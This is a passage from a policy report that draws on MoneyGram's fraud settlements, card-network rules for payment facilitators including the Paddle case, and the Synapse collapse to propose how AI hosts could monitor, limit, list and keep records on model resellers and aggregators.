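MoneyGram forfeited $100 million in 2012 and accepted an outside monitor for five years. It had to recheck its files on every agent with more than one fraud complaint in any 30-day period since 2009. Two other terms were aimed at the sales department's power to veto closures. MoneyGram had to send the government a quarterly list of agent closures that its compliance staff had recommended and the company had refused, with reasons, and any executive who failed a compliance review lost that year's bonus.

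In 2018 MoneyGram admitted that it had broken its deferred prosecution agreement. A new system for blocking known fraudsters had not worked properly from April 2015 to October 2016, and MoneyGram had told the government that the rise in fraud was largely due to outside circumstances. The company let through at least $125 million in additional fraud, according to the Department of Justice's *Joint Motion to Amend and Extend the Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2018). It forfeited $125 million, and prosecutors extended the agreement to May 2021. Among other new duties, MoneyGram had two business days to block anyone named as the recipient in a complaint.

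In a parallel case, the FTC (2018) alleged that MoneyGram closed small family shops for fraud but was lenient with large chains. MoneyGram neither admitted nor denied the allegations. At some locations of one chain, fraud allegedly made up more than a quarter or even half of transfers, yet MoneyGram suspended none of that chain's locations before about May 2017. Its policy was to terminate a chain only if the chain itself was complicit, although the 2009 order applied to each location separately. Some contracts with large chains gave MoneyGram no right to terminate individual locations.

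The government returned the forfeited money to victims through refund programmes. It had finished distributing the first $100 million by June 2021, when the Department of Justice (2021) moved to dismiss the charges against MoneyGram. According to FindKnowDo's *FTC and DOJ Order MoneyGram to Pay $115 Million in Refunds*, $115 million from the later forfeiture went to nearly 40,000 people, an average of about $2,900 each. These victims did not have to prove that MoneyGram owed them a duty of care, a requirement that defeats most suits against correspondent banks.

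Both companies must now also refund some fraudulent transfers. Western Union must do so if it failed to follow its anti-fraud procedures. MoneyGram must do so when its agents failed to follow the applicable policies, according to the Department of Justice's *MoneyGram International Inc. Agrees to Extend Deferred Prosecution Agreement, Forfeits $125 Million*. The MoneyGram requirement comes closest to treating an agent's lapse as the company's own.

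### Whether fraud fell

MoneyGram closed more than 250 outlets in March and April 2009 and over 150 agents in the next six months. It received about 27,000 fraud reports worldwide in 2008 and about 26,500 in 2012. These figures come from different documents and may not count complaints the same way, but they give little sign of a lasting fall. Reports then rose to about 75,600 in 2016, while MoneyGram was under both the FTC's order and the prosecutors' agreement. More victims may have known how to complain, but the failed blocking system certainly let more fraud through.

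Complaints about MoneyGram fell significantly in 2017. The FTC notes that the company had begun to discipline agents more seriously, especially large chains, but it had also replaced its failed blocking system in October 2016. Either change could explain the fall. The FTC (2017) found that Western Union improved after 2012 but still often failed to suspend bad locations promptly. Neither record shows whether scammers gave up or told their victims to pay another way.

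### Which AI resellers resemble agents

A money-transfer company bears more responsibility for its agents than a correspondent bank does for its respondents because it has more control over them. It chooses its agents, lets them use its brand, writes their contracts, pays them per transaction and can stop any transfer on its own system. A correspondent bank can also stop a payment, but the respondent has its own customers, brand and supervisor.

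The closest AI equivalent of a money-transfer agent is a firm that sells a provider's model under the provider's name and terms, for a commission, while the provider runs the model. The sale of Claude on Azure partly fits this description, because Anthropic runs the model there and can refuse a request. On Bedrock, Anthropic cannot see or stop individual misuse, so Amazon is the better candidate to hold responsible.

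A wrapper with its own brand and terms is more like a respondent bank, even if the provider runs the model. An aggregator falls in between because it sells models under their own names but opens and bills its own customer accounts. An unauthorised reseller is like a shop that puts up a Western Union sign without a contract. The provider never appointed the reseller and shouldn't be liable as its principal, though the provider may still be careless in letting the reseller open accounts.

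If providers were fully responsible, they might drop small resellers, as correspondents dropped small banks, and keep large ones that are harder to discipline. MoneyGram, for example, was allegedly lenient towards chains. A contract with a large AI reseller should therefore let the provider cut off one customer or product without ending the whole relationship.

### Measuring misuse by reseller

Providers could calculate a misuse rate for each reseller, such as misuse reports per thousand users, much as MoneyGram counted complaints against each shop. But while a defrauded MoneyGram customer could call within days, someone who receives a convincing scam email rarely knows that a model wrote it, and almost never knows which reseller supplied the model. Providers would therefore have to rely more on their own detection.

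| Measure | How to calculate it | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse reports | Outside complaints per thousand active users | Few victims can identify the reseller, and false user codes inflate the number of users |
| Confirmed misuse | Cases that staff have verified, per million requests | A reseller that serves security researchers attracts more scrutiny |
| Linked misuse | Share of requests from confirmed abusers and accounts tied to them by payment or network records | Students on one campus network may look connected |
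| Return rate | Share of removed users who reappear within 30 days | A reseller can give a banned user a new code |
| Response time | Days from the provider's warning to the user's removal | Fast removal means little if the user can return |

Suppose a large reseller has 200,000 users and 300 confirmed cases of misuse, and a small one has 2,000 users and 60 cases. The large reseller has five times as many cases, but its rate is 1.5 per thousand users, compared with 30 for the small one. The provider needs both the count and the rate, because the large reseller may still be responsible for more harm. The provider should also calculate rates for each app that buys through an aggregator. Otherwise the average across 5,000 honest apps could hide one that exists mainly for misuse, just as a chain's average could hide a corrupt location.

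Rates are unreliable for small apps, since one mistaken flag gives an app with 100 users a rate of 10 per thousand. The FTC's order dealt with this by requiring an investigation after two complaints, and suspension if the company missed its deadline. An AI provider could do the same for spam or fake reviews. One case of credible help with a biological weapon should be enough to suspend access immediately.

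The staff who decide these cases should not need a sales manager's approval. If an executive overrules them, the provider should record who did it and why, and send the record to its board.

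## Card network rules for payment facilitators and terminated merchants

MoneyGram's fraud and sales staff argued for years over how many complaints should close a shop, and any rule they agreed on applied only to MoneyGram's own agents. Visa and Mastercard set limits for every seller on their networks and require banks to record the sellers they terminate, so that other banks can see the record.

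### From the card network to the smallest seller

To take card payments, a shop normally needs an account with an acquiring bank, or acquirer, which has a contract with Visa and Mastercard. A woman who sells a few candles online brings in too little money to justify the paperwork. She signs up instead with a payment facilitator such as Stripe or PayPal, which uses one master account at an acquirer for thousands of small sellers, its sub-merchants. When a customer buys a $40 candle:

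1. The facilitator sends the charge to its acquirer.
2. The acquirer passes it through Visa to the issuer, the bank that gave the customer the card.
3. The issuer pays the acquirer, which pays the facilitator.
4. The facilitator pays the candle maker and keeps a fee.

If the customer disputes the charge, the issuer refunds them and takes the $40 back from the acquirer, which takes it from the facilitator, which takes it from the candle maker. This reversal is called a chargeback. A firm that can't collect from the next one in the chain bears the loss.

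Contracts rather than statutes assign most of the duties along the chain from card network to merchant. Visa's rules govern its client banks, and its advice to merchants refers them to their agreement with the acquirer for anything further. The acquirer's contract binds the facilitator, and the facilitator's contract binds the merchant. Mastercard (2026) prescribes some of the terms of the facilitator's contract with the merchant, although Mastercard does not sign it.

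### What facilitators and acquirers must do

The most convenient summary of the rules is in the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* (2025), which the agency filed against a payment company called Paddle:

- A facilitator must register with the networks and the acquirer, and register again as high-risk if it serves sellers such as telemarketers.
- It must screen each sub-merchant before sign-up, monitor its website and products for illegal activity and deceptive marketing, and drop those that harm the payment system.
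- It may not process payments for another facilitator.
- It may only sign sub-merchants in the same country as the acquirer.
- A sub-merchant whose sales pass a yearly limit must sign a contract directly with the acquirer.

In 2020, an acquirer had to deal directly with a seller once its annual sales passed $100,000 under Visa's rules or $1 million under Mastercard's. By 2025, Visa had raised its limit to $1 million.

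Mastercard's payment messages also have fields for the sub-merchant's name and the facilitator's identifying number, according to the rules for Mastercard's switch, which routes payments. The acquirer and the network can use these fields to count disputes against the candle maker separately from those against the facilitator's other customers.

The card networks prohibit illegal sales and require registration and fees for many other risky trades. According to Mastercard's *New and Updated Specialty Merchant Registration Program Fees* (2025), an acquirer pays $50,000 a year for a high-risk licence and $1,000 a year for each merchant it registers. The categories include cryptocurrency, sweepstakes casinos, and online sales of medicines and tobacco, according to TabaPay's *New Mastercard Specialty Merchant Fees*. Acquirers and facilitators can add their own prohibitions. For example, Adyen,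 Stripe and Wells Fargo have restricted or banned trades such as remote technical support.

Both networks hold the acquirer responsible for the facilitator's sub-merchants. This resembles FATF's rule on reliance more than the American safe harbor, because an acquirer that vetted its facilitator carefully still owes the refund. The networks have also left more of the vetting to acquirers. Until August 2026, Visa itself certified facilitators in Central and Eastern Europe, the Middle East and Africa, but acquirers there now simply register them as their agents.

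### A fraudulent seller, month by month

The main measure in the program that Visa introduced in 2025 is a monthly ratio for online and other remote sales (Visa 2025). Visa adds the number of sales that banks reported as fraud to the number that customers disputed, and divides by the number of completed sales. A sale can count twice if the bank reports it and the customer disputes it. Since April 2026, a seller in the United States, Canada, Europe or the Asia-Pacific region has been over the limit in any month when its ratio is at least 1.5 per cent and it has at least 1,500 reports and disputes combined.

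Suppose a swindler signs up with a payment facilitator to sell $60 computer-repair software. His passport is real, his website looks ordinary, and he forecasts sales of $60,000 a month. In May he starts showing people fake virus warnings to get them to buy it.

| Month | Visa sales | Fraud reports and disputes | Ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | 1,000 | 4 | 0.4% | Under both limits |
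| May | 15,000 | 300 | 2% | Ratio too high, but too few cases |
| June | 30,000 | 1,200 | 4% | Ratio too high, but too few cases |
| July | 40,000 | 2,000 | 5% | Over both limits |

Visa identifies the merchant for July, by which time his customers have paid about $5.2 million. The sales limit would have exposed him sooner, because his total sales pass $1 million at the start of June, when he needs a direct contract and the acquirer has to look at his business.

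The fee for an excessive seller is $8 per report or dispute, according to Checkout.com's *Update to the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program (VAMP)*. July's cases would cost $16,000, against sales of $2.4 million. Visa gives newly identified sellers a 90-day grace period, according to the processor Solidgate, so nobody would pay until October. The contracts then pass the fees from the acquirer to the facilitator and on to the swindler. If he has emptied his bank account, the facilitator pays the fees and the refunds, and if the facilitator goes bankrupt, the acquirer pays them. Facilitators therefore often hold back part of a risky seller's money as a reserve.

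Visa puts more pressure on the acquirer. It charges the acquirer $4 for every report and dispute if the combined ratio for all its sellers reaches 0.5 per cent. An acquirer with 10 million sales a month and a ratio of 0.55 per cent would owe $220,000 a month. At 0.7 per cent the fee doubles to $8, but it applies only to reports and disputes from sellers whose own ratio is at least 0.5 per cent.

The older Visa program was stricter with individual sellers. According to Chase's *Visa Dispute & Fraud Monitoring Programs Guide* (2022), it applied to sellers with at least 100 disputes and a dispute ratio of at least 0.9 per cent, and a seller that stayed in it for more than a year could lose the right to take Visa cards. It would probably have caught the swindler in May. The current program leaves small and medium-sized frauds to the acquirer, which has a reason to find them only if their combined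 total is large.

A Mastercard rule in force since 24 July 2026 gives acquirers and facilitators 72 hours to investigate a possible scam seller, according to Corepay's *Mastercard's New Scam Merchant Rules in 2026*. If they confirm the scam, they must stop processing the seller's payments at once. Cartis Payments' *The burden is shifting. Do we applaud or condemn Mastercard?* objects that the triggers, such as high chargebacks and complaints from issuers, appear only after people have lost money. Both companies sell payment services to merchants, but the objection fits the example, in which May's disputes come after May's sales.

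### How Paddle hid its sellers

Paddle, a British company, handles payments for software firms. It told processors it was a reseller and the "merchant of record", the business legally responsible for a sale. The FTC alleged that Paddle was really an unregistered payment facilitator, since it did not market or support the software and passed the money on to the software firms after deducting a fee. Paddle ran thousands of firms' sales through accounts in its own name at registered facilitators, including Stripe and PayPal.

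One of Paddle's clients was PC Vark, an Indian company that used false virus warnings to sell fake diagnostic software. Buyers had to phone a call centre to activate the software, and the staff there pressed them to spend hundreds of dollars more. Between 2017 and 2019 Paddle processed more than $11 million for PC Vark through at least ten accounts under various names. PC Vark's chargeback rate exceeded the networks' limit, then 1 per cent, in 16 of 17 months.

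Paddle's chief executive told his board in July 2018 that Paddle "can absorb the higher chargeback rate" because processors and card companies looked at Paddle's total. The FTC alleged that when Visa began to track disputes by the name on customers' card statements, Paddle changed the names so that Visa would see only Paddle. Paddle also paid for services that warned it of a dispute before the network recorded one, and it refunded the customer at once, which kept the dispute from being counted. Visa's current ratio still leaves out disputes that a seller settles this way, though Checkout.com notes that the bank's fraud report on the same sale counts.

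PC Vark might escape Visa's current limit for individual sellers even without Paddle's help. It sold over $1 million a month at its peak. At $60 a sale, $1 million is about 16,700 sales, and a 3 per cent dispute rate would produce 500 disputes, a third of the current minimum. Fraud reports would add to the count, but probably not enough to reach the minimum.

From 2020, Paddle processed over $37 million for a similar business, Reimage. Paddle had taken more than $500,000 in payments from Reimage's customers before Reimage finished an identity check that Paddle said should take five minutes. Reimage's registered owners turned out to be stand-ins. The processor Adyen closed Paddle's account because it kept finding bad sellers among Paddle's clients, and Paddle moved to other processors.

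Paddle settled for $5 million in June 2025 without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC (2025) said the money would go towards refunds for Reimage's victims. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson defended the case as a better use of the agency's resources than pursuing foreign scams one at a time, according to PYMNTS's *Paddle to Pay $5 Million to Settle FTC Allegations*. American authorities face the same choice with AI resellers abroad, who are hard to reach but need accounts at American hosts.

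The settlement terms in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* (2025) are stricter than Visa's program. Paddle must investigate any client that had a chargeback rate above 0.9 per cent and more than 75 chargebacks a month in two of the past six months. It must then close the client's accounts within 90 days, unless it can show by clear and convincing evidence that the business is honest. For clients with sales above $2 million a year and for high-risk clients, such as telemarketers and sellers of technical support, it must calculate chargeback rates every month and regularly review websites and customer complaints. It must also make test purchases from high-risk clients every quarter. Each quarter, it must give each facilitator it uses a list of the clients whose payments that facilitator handles.

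### The shared list of terminated merchants

Paddle dropped PC Vark in January 2019 but did not report it to any acquirer, facilitator or network. It had instead arranged a referral fee for passing PC Vark to another processor.

Under card network rules, an acquirer or facilitator that drops a seller for fraud or harm to the payment system must add the seller to a shared database. Mastercard's is called MATCH (Member Alert to Control High-Risk Merchants), and Visa runs a similar one. Acquirers must search MATCH before they sign a new seller. An entry names the business and its main owners, gives a reason code, and normally stays for five years. Some codes cover dishonesty, such as laundering (running another business's sales through one's own account), or excessive chargebacks. Others cover insolvency or failure to meet the industry's data-security standard, which can also happen to an honest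 business.

An acquirer uses the identity theft code when it believes somebody opened an account in another person's name, so the entry can name the victim.

Merchants complain that they learn of a listing only when other processors turn them away, and that the firm that listed them decides whether to correct it. That firm has little reason to spend time on a former customer. Mastercard replies that it does not verify the entries and that the list is only informational, so an acquirer may still sign a listed seller after making its own inquiries. This describes the rule accurately but does little to answer the complaint, because an acquirer that signs a listed seller takes on a known risk for a small fee, and many will refuse. The Paddle order goes further than Mastercard's rule and forbids Paddle to serve anyone it knows, or has reason to know, is on the list.

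Nobody appears to have published how many MATCH entries are wrong. Regulators also worry about unfair exclusion from payments more generally. PYMNTS reported that in March 2026 the FTC warned four payment companies not to refuse customers over their political or religious beliefs.

### Naming the app and setting a usage limit

A host could require an aggregator to attach a registered number to every request, showing which app it came from. Unlike a code for each user, the number would identify a business the aggregator has already vetted and reveal nothing about the app's users. If Amazon, Google and Anthropic all used the same number for the same app, they could add up its traffic across their services, and the app could not hide its total by splitting requests between them unless it registered twice.

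Paddle's renamed charges show that an intermediary can falsify this information. To detect this, the host would have to buy from several apps itself and check which numbers arrived. Aggregators would also object that the numbers reveal their best customers to a host that might want to sell to them directly. The Paddle order limits a similar risk by letting Paddle require a confidentiality agreement before it gives dispute data to acquirers and networks.

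Hosts could also require a direct contract once an app's use passes a set level, for example $100,000 a year at official prices. The host would then check the app's owners and purpose itself. This rule would help most against model copying. Hosts would have to add up use across all accounts with the same owners, since PC Vark had at least ten accounts and Reimage divided its sales among several processors. Even then, the rule would have missed much of the traffic that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba's affiliates if the 25,000 accounts behind it looked unrelated.

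A usage limit won't stop someone who needs only five dangerous answers. Registration by type of business works better in that case. Resellers of any size could register and accept stricter checks before offering a model like Claude Fable. But a flat fee like Mastercard's would hurt a two-person app far more than a large aggregator, so hosts should charge by volume or not at all.

The ban on one payment facilitator operating behind another is simple to copy for AI resale. An aggregator could serve apps but not other aggregators. A small aggregator can usually open its own account with a host, unlike a small bank that depends on a nested account.

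### A shared list of terminated AI resellers

A reseller that Anthropic bans can apply to Google or OpenAI the next day. With a shared list, a host that closed a reseller's account for stolen cards, false identities or deliberate resale to banned users would add the reseller to the list, and other hosts would check it before opening an account. Each entry would need to name the owners, because a reseller can change its company name, as PC Vark did twice within weeks.

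The AI industry has no equivalent of Visa that could impose such a list. The hosts would have to create one together, or the main developers could require it in their contracts with cloud platforms. It would work best against registered companies with something to lose. A reseller with 20,000 fraudulent accounts can withstand a listing as easily as a ban, and the names on those accounts may belong to people it recruited or whose documents it stole. Those people would then suffer the effects of being listed for years, like the identity-theft victims on MATCH.

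The American constitution's guarantee of due process binds the government, not private companies, so a wrongly listed reseller would depend on its contract or a suit for defamation. The damage would be smaller than for a shop that can't take cards, because the reseller could switch to open models. It could still ruin a product built on Claude. Hosts could reduce the danger with a few rules that MATCH largely lacks:

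- Tell the reseller the reason and the main evidence before listing it, and give it ten working days to answer. The host can suspend the account meanwhile.
- Let somebody outside the host decide appeals.
- Mark a reseller that a hacker or rogue customer exploited differently from one that took part.
- Delete minor entries after one year and serious ones after five.

Notice would help some dishonest resellers move their customers elsewhere before the listing appears. That drawback seems acceptable because the account would already be suspended and notice would help catch mistakes.

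Antitrust law is the more serious obstacle. Hosts compete with each other, and many of the resellers they might list undercut their prices. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), American dress designers agreed not to sell to shops that stocked copies of their designs. The Supreme Court held the boycott unlawful and said it would be unlawful even if the copying was a legal wrong. An agreement among AI developers to refuse anyone who had distilled their models would look uncomfortably similar.

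Hosts would be safer sharing facts about resellers than agreeing to refuse them. In *Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States* (1925), the Supreme Court allowed cement makers to exchange information that helped them detect contractors obtaining cement by fraud. A lawful list would probably record what happened and let each host decide alone whether to serve the reseller, as Mastercard says acquirers may do. An independent body should run the list, which should have no reason code for low prices or for selling a competitor's model. A code for distillation would be the hardest to defend, so hosts could begin with codes for stolen cards and forged documents, since honest competitors don't need to use either.

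## Synapse, Evolve and the sponsor banks of 2024

A shared list of banned resellers would help a host turn away a bad firm but not find that firm's customers. If the reseller kept the only records of them, those records could disappear with it. In 2024 an American company called Synapse Financial Technologies collapsed while it kept the records that four banks needed to work out whose money they were holding. Nineteen months later, many customers were still waiting for their money.

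### Three firms behind one account

In banking-as-a-service, a licensed bank holds the money and a financial technology company, or fintech, runs the app and deals with the customer. The fintech needs the bank because it has no banking licence. The bank, known as the sponsor bank, gains deposits and fees without having to find customers. A middleware company often connects the two, and it may also keep the records. Suppose a nurse in Denver saves $8,000 through a fintech's app:

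1. She opens an account in the app and transfers the money from her ordinary bank.
2. The money goes into a pooled account at the sponsor bank, along with the savings of thousands of other people. Bankers call this a "for benefit of", or FBO, account.
3. The middleware company records that $8,000 of the pool belongs to her.
4. When she spends $50 with the app's card, the middleware company subtracts it from her balance and instructs a bank to pay.

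The sponsor bank's own books may show only the total in the pool, so the bank needs the middleware company's ledger to know the nurse's share.

Synapse connected about 100 fintechs to American Bank, AMG National Trust, Evolve Bank & Trust and Lineage Bank, according to the *Amended Chapter 11 Trustee's Initial Status Report* (McWilliams, 2024). It often used several banks for one fintech, so a customer's deposits could go into one bank while her withdrawals came out of another. One bank's pool could then grow while another's shrank, and only a ledger covering all four banks could show whether the totals were right. From 2020 Synapse also ran a brokerage subsidiary, which moved about $650 million from Evolve to AMG and other banks. The two companies shared staff and a ledger database.

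### From bankruptcy to frozen accounts

There were warnings before the collapse. In 2023 Synapse's audit committee hired the consultancy Kroll to audit and reconcile the ledgers. Lineage says it discovered in autumn 2023 that Synapse had transferred about $60 million of customers' money into a reserve account that secured Synapse's own obligations to the bank. Lineage moved the money to an account for the customers and ended its contract with Synapse in March 2024.

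Synapse filed for bankruptcy on 22 April 2024 and asked the court to approve a sale of its assets to the payments company TabaPay for $9.7 million. TabaPay would buy only if Synapse settled a dispute with Evolve, and by 9 May the settlement had fallen through. On 13 May Evolve told the court that it had to freeze customers' accounts because Synapse had denied it access to the computer system. The companies disagreed about who was to blame, but none disputed that customers had lost access to their money.

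The banks had no complete ledger for any day after 17 May. A week later, Synapse dismissed its remaining staff and Jelena McWilliams became the trustee running the bankrupt company. She had once chaired the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures Americans' bank deposits and supervises many smaller banks.

More than 100,000 customers were affected, according to National Law Review's *When Your Bank Fails* (2026). Some said they had lost most of their life savings or could not pay for food or rent, according to a complaint quoted in Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB files complaint against Synapse Financial Technologies* (2025). Deposit insurance did not help them because it pays out when a bank fails, and Synapse was not a bank.

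### What the trustee found

In early June the ledgers showed about $265 million owed to customers, but the banks held about $180 million. By 20 June the estimated gap was $65 million to $96 million, according to *Chapter 11 Trustee's Third Status Report* (McWilliams, 2024). The banks also held about $31 million in interest and rebate payments, and nobody knew how much of that belonged to customers. The gap was in the pooled accounts, and nobody had reported a shortfall in the ordinary deposit accounts that Synapse had opened at the banks.

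The trustee had trouble both getting to the records and reading them. Evolve said it could not interpret the ledger without people who knew the system, and those people had lost their jobs. A forensic accounting firm quoted a fee that the estate could not pay. The records were on AWS and MongoDB, a database service, and Synapse had stopped paying its bills. Both companies agreed to keep their services running after the trustee warned them of the harm to customers. She had heard that only two former engineers knew the master credentials for the AWS account, but both told her they had no access.

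The banks also disagreed about whose customers these were. AMG said it had no official relationship with any fintech or its users. Lineage said it had never made an agreement with them. Evolve said that most belonged to Synapse's brokerage subsidiary, which by then had no employees, and that Evolve therefore had no authority to decide who should get what.

The fintechs' own records were the most useful substitute. AMG asked each fintech to confirm its customers' balances, and nearly all did. By 20 June AMG had paid about $99 million to over 31,000 people. But a fintech could confirm only what it owed each customer, not which bank held the money.

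### What customers got back

By June 2025 the banks had paid out most of the roughly $219 million they had held, according to PYMNTS's *Synapse Bankruptcy Trustee Seeks Chapter 7 or Dismissal*, but the gap was still $65 million to $95 million. The trustee told the court she could not determine its exact size, partly because some banks had refused to share their data voluntarily (*Synapse Financial Trustee Seeks to End Chapter 11 Case*). American Banker's *Synapse bankruptcy dismissed, CFPB may start paying victims* reports that Evolve accuses Synapse of keeping inconsistent records and the other banks of withholding information. The Justice Department had opened a criminal investigation by March 2025 (Fortune, 2025).

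Judge Martin Barash dismissed the bankruptcy on 12 November 2025, after an auction produced no viable bidder, according to Bloomberg Law's *Synapse Bankruptcy Dismissed After Fintech's Failed Sale Effort* (2025). By then the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) had found another way to compensate customers. In August it had accused Synapse of failing to keep adequate records of where customers' money was and to make sure those records matched the banks'. Synapse agreed to a penalty of $1, which gave the victims access to a fund that the bureau fills with penalties from its other cases.

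On 28 November the bureau allocated $46,248,291 to them, according to the CFPB's *Civil Penalty Fund*. The bureau estimates the shortfall at $60 million to $90 million, according to its *Synapse Financial Technologies, Inc*, so the allocation would cover about half to three-quarters of it.

Private suits have achieved little so far. Yotta, a savings app whose customers were among the worst affected, sued Evolve for mismanaging their money. In February 2026 a federal judge dismissed the case because Synapse should have been a defendant too (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *Evolve Bank Dodges Yotta Suit Over Synapse-Linked Funds Misuse*). Yotta may try again in a state court (Ruscoe, 2026, *Evolve Bank Freed From Fintech Yotta's Fraud Suit, For Now*). In May customers were still opposing an Arkansas bank's attempt to escape a proposed class action (Konieczny, 2026, *Consumers Say Bank Can't Escape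 Fintech Collapse Suit*); Evolve is based in Arkansas. California fined Yotta $1 million over false claims about deposit insurance (Keely, 2026, *Fintech Yotta To Pay Calif. $1M Over False FDIC Claims*).

### The orders against Evolve, Blue Ridge and others

The Federal Reserve and Arkansas's bank supervisor issued an order against Evolve on 11 June 2024, seven weeks after the bankruptcy. It rests on examinations whose reports date from August 2023 and January 2024, so supervisors had found the weaknesses before Synapse failed. National Law Review lists a failure to reconcile Synapse's pooled accounts among the grounds, but the Federal Reserve's *Cease and Desist Order* never mentions Synapse. It cites poor risk management of Evolve's fintech business and breaches of anti-money-laundering rules, and it required:

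- a plan that makes clear which ledgers the bank keeps and which the fintechs keep, including during a serious disruption;
- a customer due diligence programme that verifies customers' identity, source of wealth and business activities, with a timetable for repairing the files of existing fintech customers;
- an independent review of the fintechs' wire transfers from April to September 2023, to find suspicious activity that the bank had not reported;
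- the supervisors' written approval before Evolve takes on any new fintech or offers an existing one a new product.

The order imposed no fine, but it bars Evolve from paying dividends without approval. It also makes the bank responsible for its fintechs' customers, which goes further than the correspondent banking rules, under which the New York bank does not have to check the furniture maker in Accra.

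The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, had issued an order against Blue Ridge Bank in Virginia in January 2024. Blue Ridge had signed an agreement in August 2022 to improve its controls, and the OCC (2024) found that it had not corrected the problems. According to Banking Dive, the order barred the bank from adding fintechs without permission and required a leverage ratio, roughly capital as a share of assets, of 10 per cent, compared with the usual 5 per cent for a well-capitalised bank.

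Blue Ridge had already begun to drop dozens of fintechs, according to American Banker's *Blue Ridge Bank has been hit with its second regulatory action*. The bank replaced its whole risk management team, left banking-as-a-service and returned to community banking. American Banker's *Blue Ridge, which erred with fintechs, exits consent order* reports that the OCC lifted the order just under 23 months after issuing it.

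The FDIC also issued orders. National Law Review's *Who Owns the Compliance Failure?* reports that in February 2024 it told Piermont Bank to review every transaction since September 2022, and that its orders that year against Lineage and Thread Bank dealt with contingency plans for an orderly end to important fintech relationships. A later order on Lineage, dated 24 June 2026, is mostly about the bank's finances. It requires a three-year business plan, a capital plan and fewer brokered deposits, which a bank obtains through middlemen, according to PYMNTS's *Former Synapse Partner Lineage Bank Agrees to FDIC Consent Order* (2026). Lineage agreed without admitting or denying the charges. In September it became Harpeth Bank & Trust and turned to community banking, according to PYMNTS's *Ex-Synapse Partner Lineage Bank Rebrands as Harpeth in Community Banking Pivot* (2026).

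It is harder to say whether sponsor banks received more than their share of such orders. National Law Review counts seven under orders between 2022 and 2025, though its table names eight. It also claims, citing unnamed industry data, that by mid-2025 banks under active orders supported close to half of the companies using banking-as-a-service. That figure counts companies, so two or three large sponsors could account for most of it. A sound comparison would need the share of sponsor banks under an order and the same share for similar banks without fintech business, and neither figure provides this.

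### Guidance, a joint statement and an unfinished rule

The principle behind these orders appears in joint guidance on third-party relationships that the three federal banking regulators issued in June 2023. A bank that uses another firm to carry out an activity remains responsible for making sure it is done safely and lawfully. National Law Review still cited the guidance as the governing principle after the CFPB made its allocation in late 2025, adding that the Bank Secrecy Act places its duties on the bank and that most fintechs have no duties under it. A contract can require the fintech to reimburse the bank for a penalty, but the regulator will still hold the bank responsible.

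In July 2024 the regulators issued a joint statement on the risks of arrangements between banks and fintechs, and asked the industry for information. The statement described good practice but created no new duties. On 17 September the FDIC went further and proposed a rule for pooled accounts from which customers can make payments.

Under the FDIC's *Recordkeeping for Custodial Accounts* (2024), a bank would have had to keep records of each owner in the pool and each owner's balance. If another firm kept the records, the bank would have needed "direct, continuous, and unrestricted access" to them (quoted in Sidley's *Banking and Financial Services Update*, 2024). It would also have had to reconcile them daily and have an independent party validate them every year (Fenwick, *FDIC Proposes More Oversight on Custodial Deposit Accounts*). An executive would have had to certify compliance annually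 (ABA Banking Journal, 2024).

With daily reconciliation, Evolve or Lineage would probably have noticed a gap within days of it appearing, while Synapse still had staff to explain it. Annual certification alone would have helped much less.

All five FDIC board members voted for the proposal, but it has not become a rule. In March 2025 the agency withdrew three other proposals but kept this one, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New Administration Outlook* (2025). The FDIC later withdrew it too, according to National Law Review, which advises lawyers to watch for a new version.

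### Whether regulators punished a business model

People in the industry often complain that regulators were punishing banks for working with fintechs at all. Some of the orders' terms support this. Evolve needs permission for every new fintech, however well run, and regulators lifted Blue Ridge's order only after the bank had left the business. The proposed rule also worried people who accepted its purpose. Sidley argued that the FDIC had "dramatically underestimated" the burden, which would probably fall on the fintechs as well. Travis Hill, then the FDIC's vice chairman, wanted a minimum size below which the rule would not apply, according to American Banker's *FDIC proposes new custodial deposit rule, finalizes merger policy*.

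The orders, however, name specific failures. Blue Ridge had more than a year to fix its anti-money-laundering controls and did not. Evolve could keep its existing fintech partners. Hill himself said that the Synapse problems would have been discovered much sooner if the banks had kept better records and reconciled them often.

This is a better answer to the complaint about regulators' reasons for acting than to the complaint about their remedies. A freeze on new partners makes sense while a bank repairs its controls, but it also leaves fintechs that did nothing wrong with fewer banks to choose from. If a regulator ever supervised AI hosts this way, it could limit this harm by restricting only the intermediaries whose records fail a test.

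### When an AI intermediary has the only user records

If an aggregator collapsed, an AI host could be in much the same position as Evolve. The host would have the requests and perhaps a code for each user, but only the aggregator could link the codes to people. If the aggregator had spread one customer's requests across several hosts, as Synapse spread one fintech's payments across several banks, no single host could reconstruct that customer's history.

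An aggregator's failure would have different consequences from Synapse's, because a host isn't holding anyone's savings. Users might lose prepaid credits, and apps that depend on the aggregator would stop working until they found another supplier. The host could stop serving a failing aggregator the same day, which a bank with frozen accounts cannot do so easily. But the host could not find out who was behind a request it had already answered. Suppose a hospital suffers a break-in in May, the aggregator closes in June, and the police bring the host a user code in July. The host can show them what the user asked, if it still has the logs, but it can't identify the user.

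The logs may not last long enough. Synapse's trustee filed her first report more than six weeks after the bankruptcy, but hosts typically delete traffic after about 30 days, even from the strongest models. A host should therefore be able to suspend deletion of an aggregator's traffic as soon as the aggregator files for bankruptcy or stops answering questions.

Each of the trustee's difficulties suggests a precaution:

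| Problem after Synapse failed | What an AI host would need |
|---|---|
| Only Synapse's ledger covered all four banks | A daily copy of the list linking user codes to accounts, kept by an independent custodian |
| Nobody left could interpret the ledger | A written description of every field, and a yearly test in which an outsider uses the copy to identify sample users |
| Nobody could find the AWS credentials, and the bills went unpaid | Storage that the custodian controls, with fees paid in advance |
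| Some banks would not share data voluntarily | A duty to answer questions about misuse that continues after the contract ends |
| The fintechs' records were the best substitute | The name and contact details of each app behind the aggregator, and the app's agreement to deal with the host directly |

The custodian's copy needs only the code, the account holder's name and contact details, the evidence of any identity check and the dates of use. The prompts can stay with the host. The custodian would release a record only in defined cases, such as when the aggregator closes or fails to answer a question about serious misuse within five working days. Because the copy would be another database that a thief could steal, it would be reasonable to require it only from aggregators and from resellers of the strongest models. A wider requirement would put the burden that Sidley warned about on a two-person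 study app.

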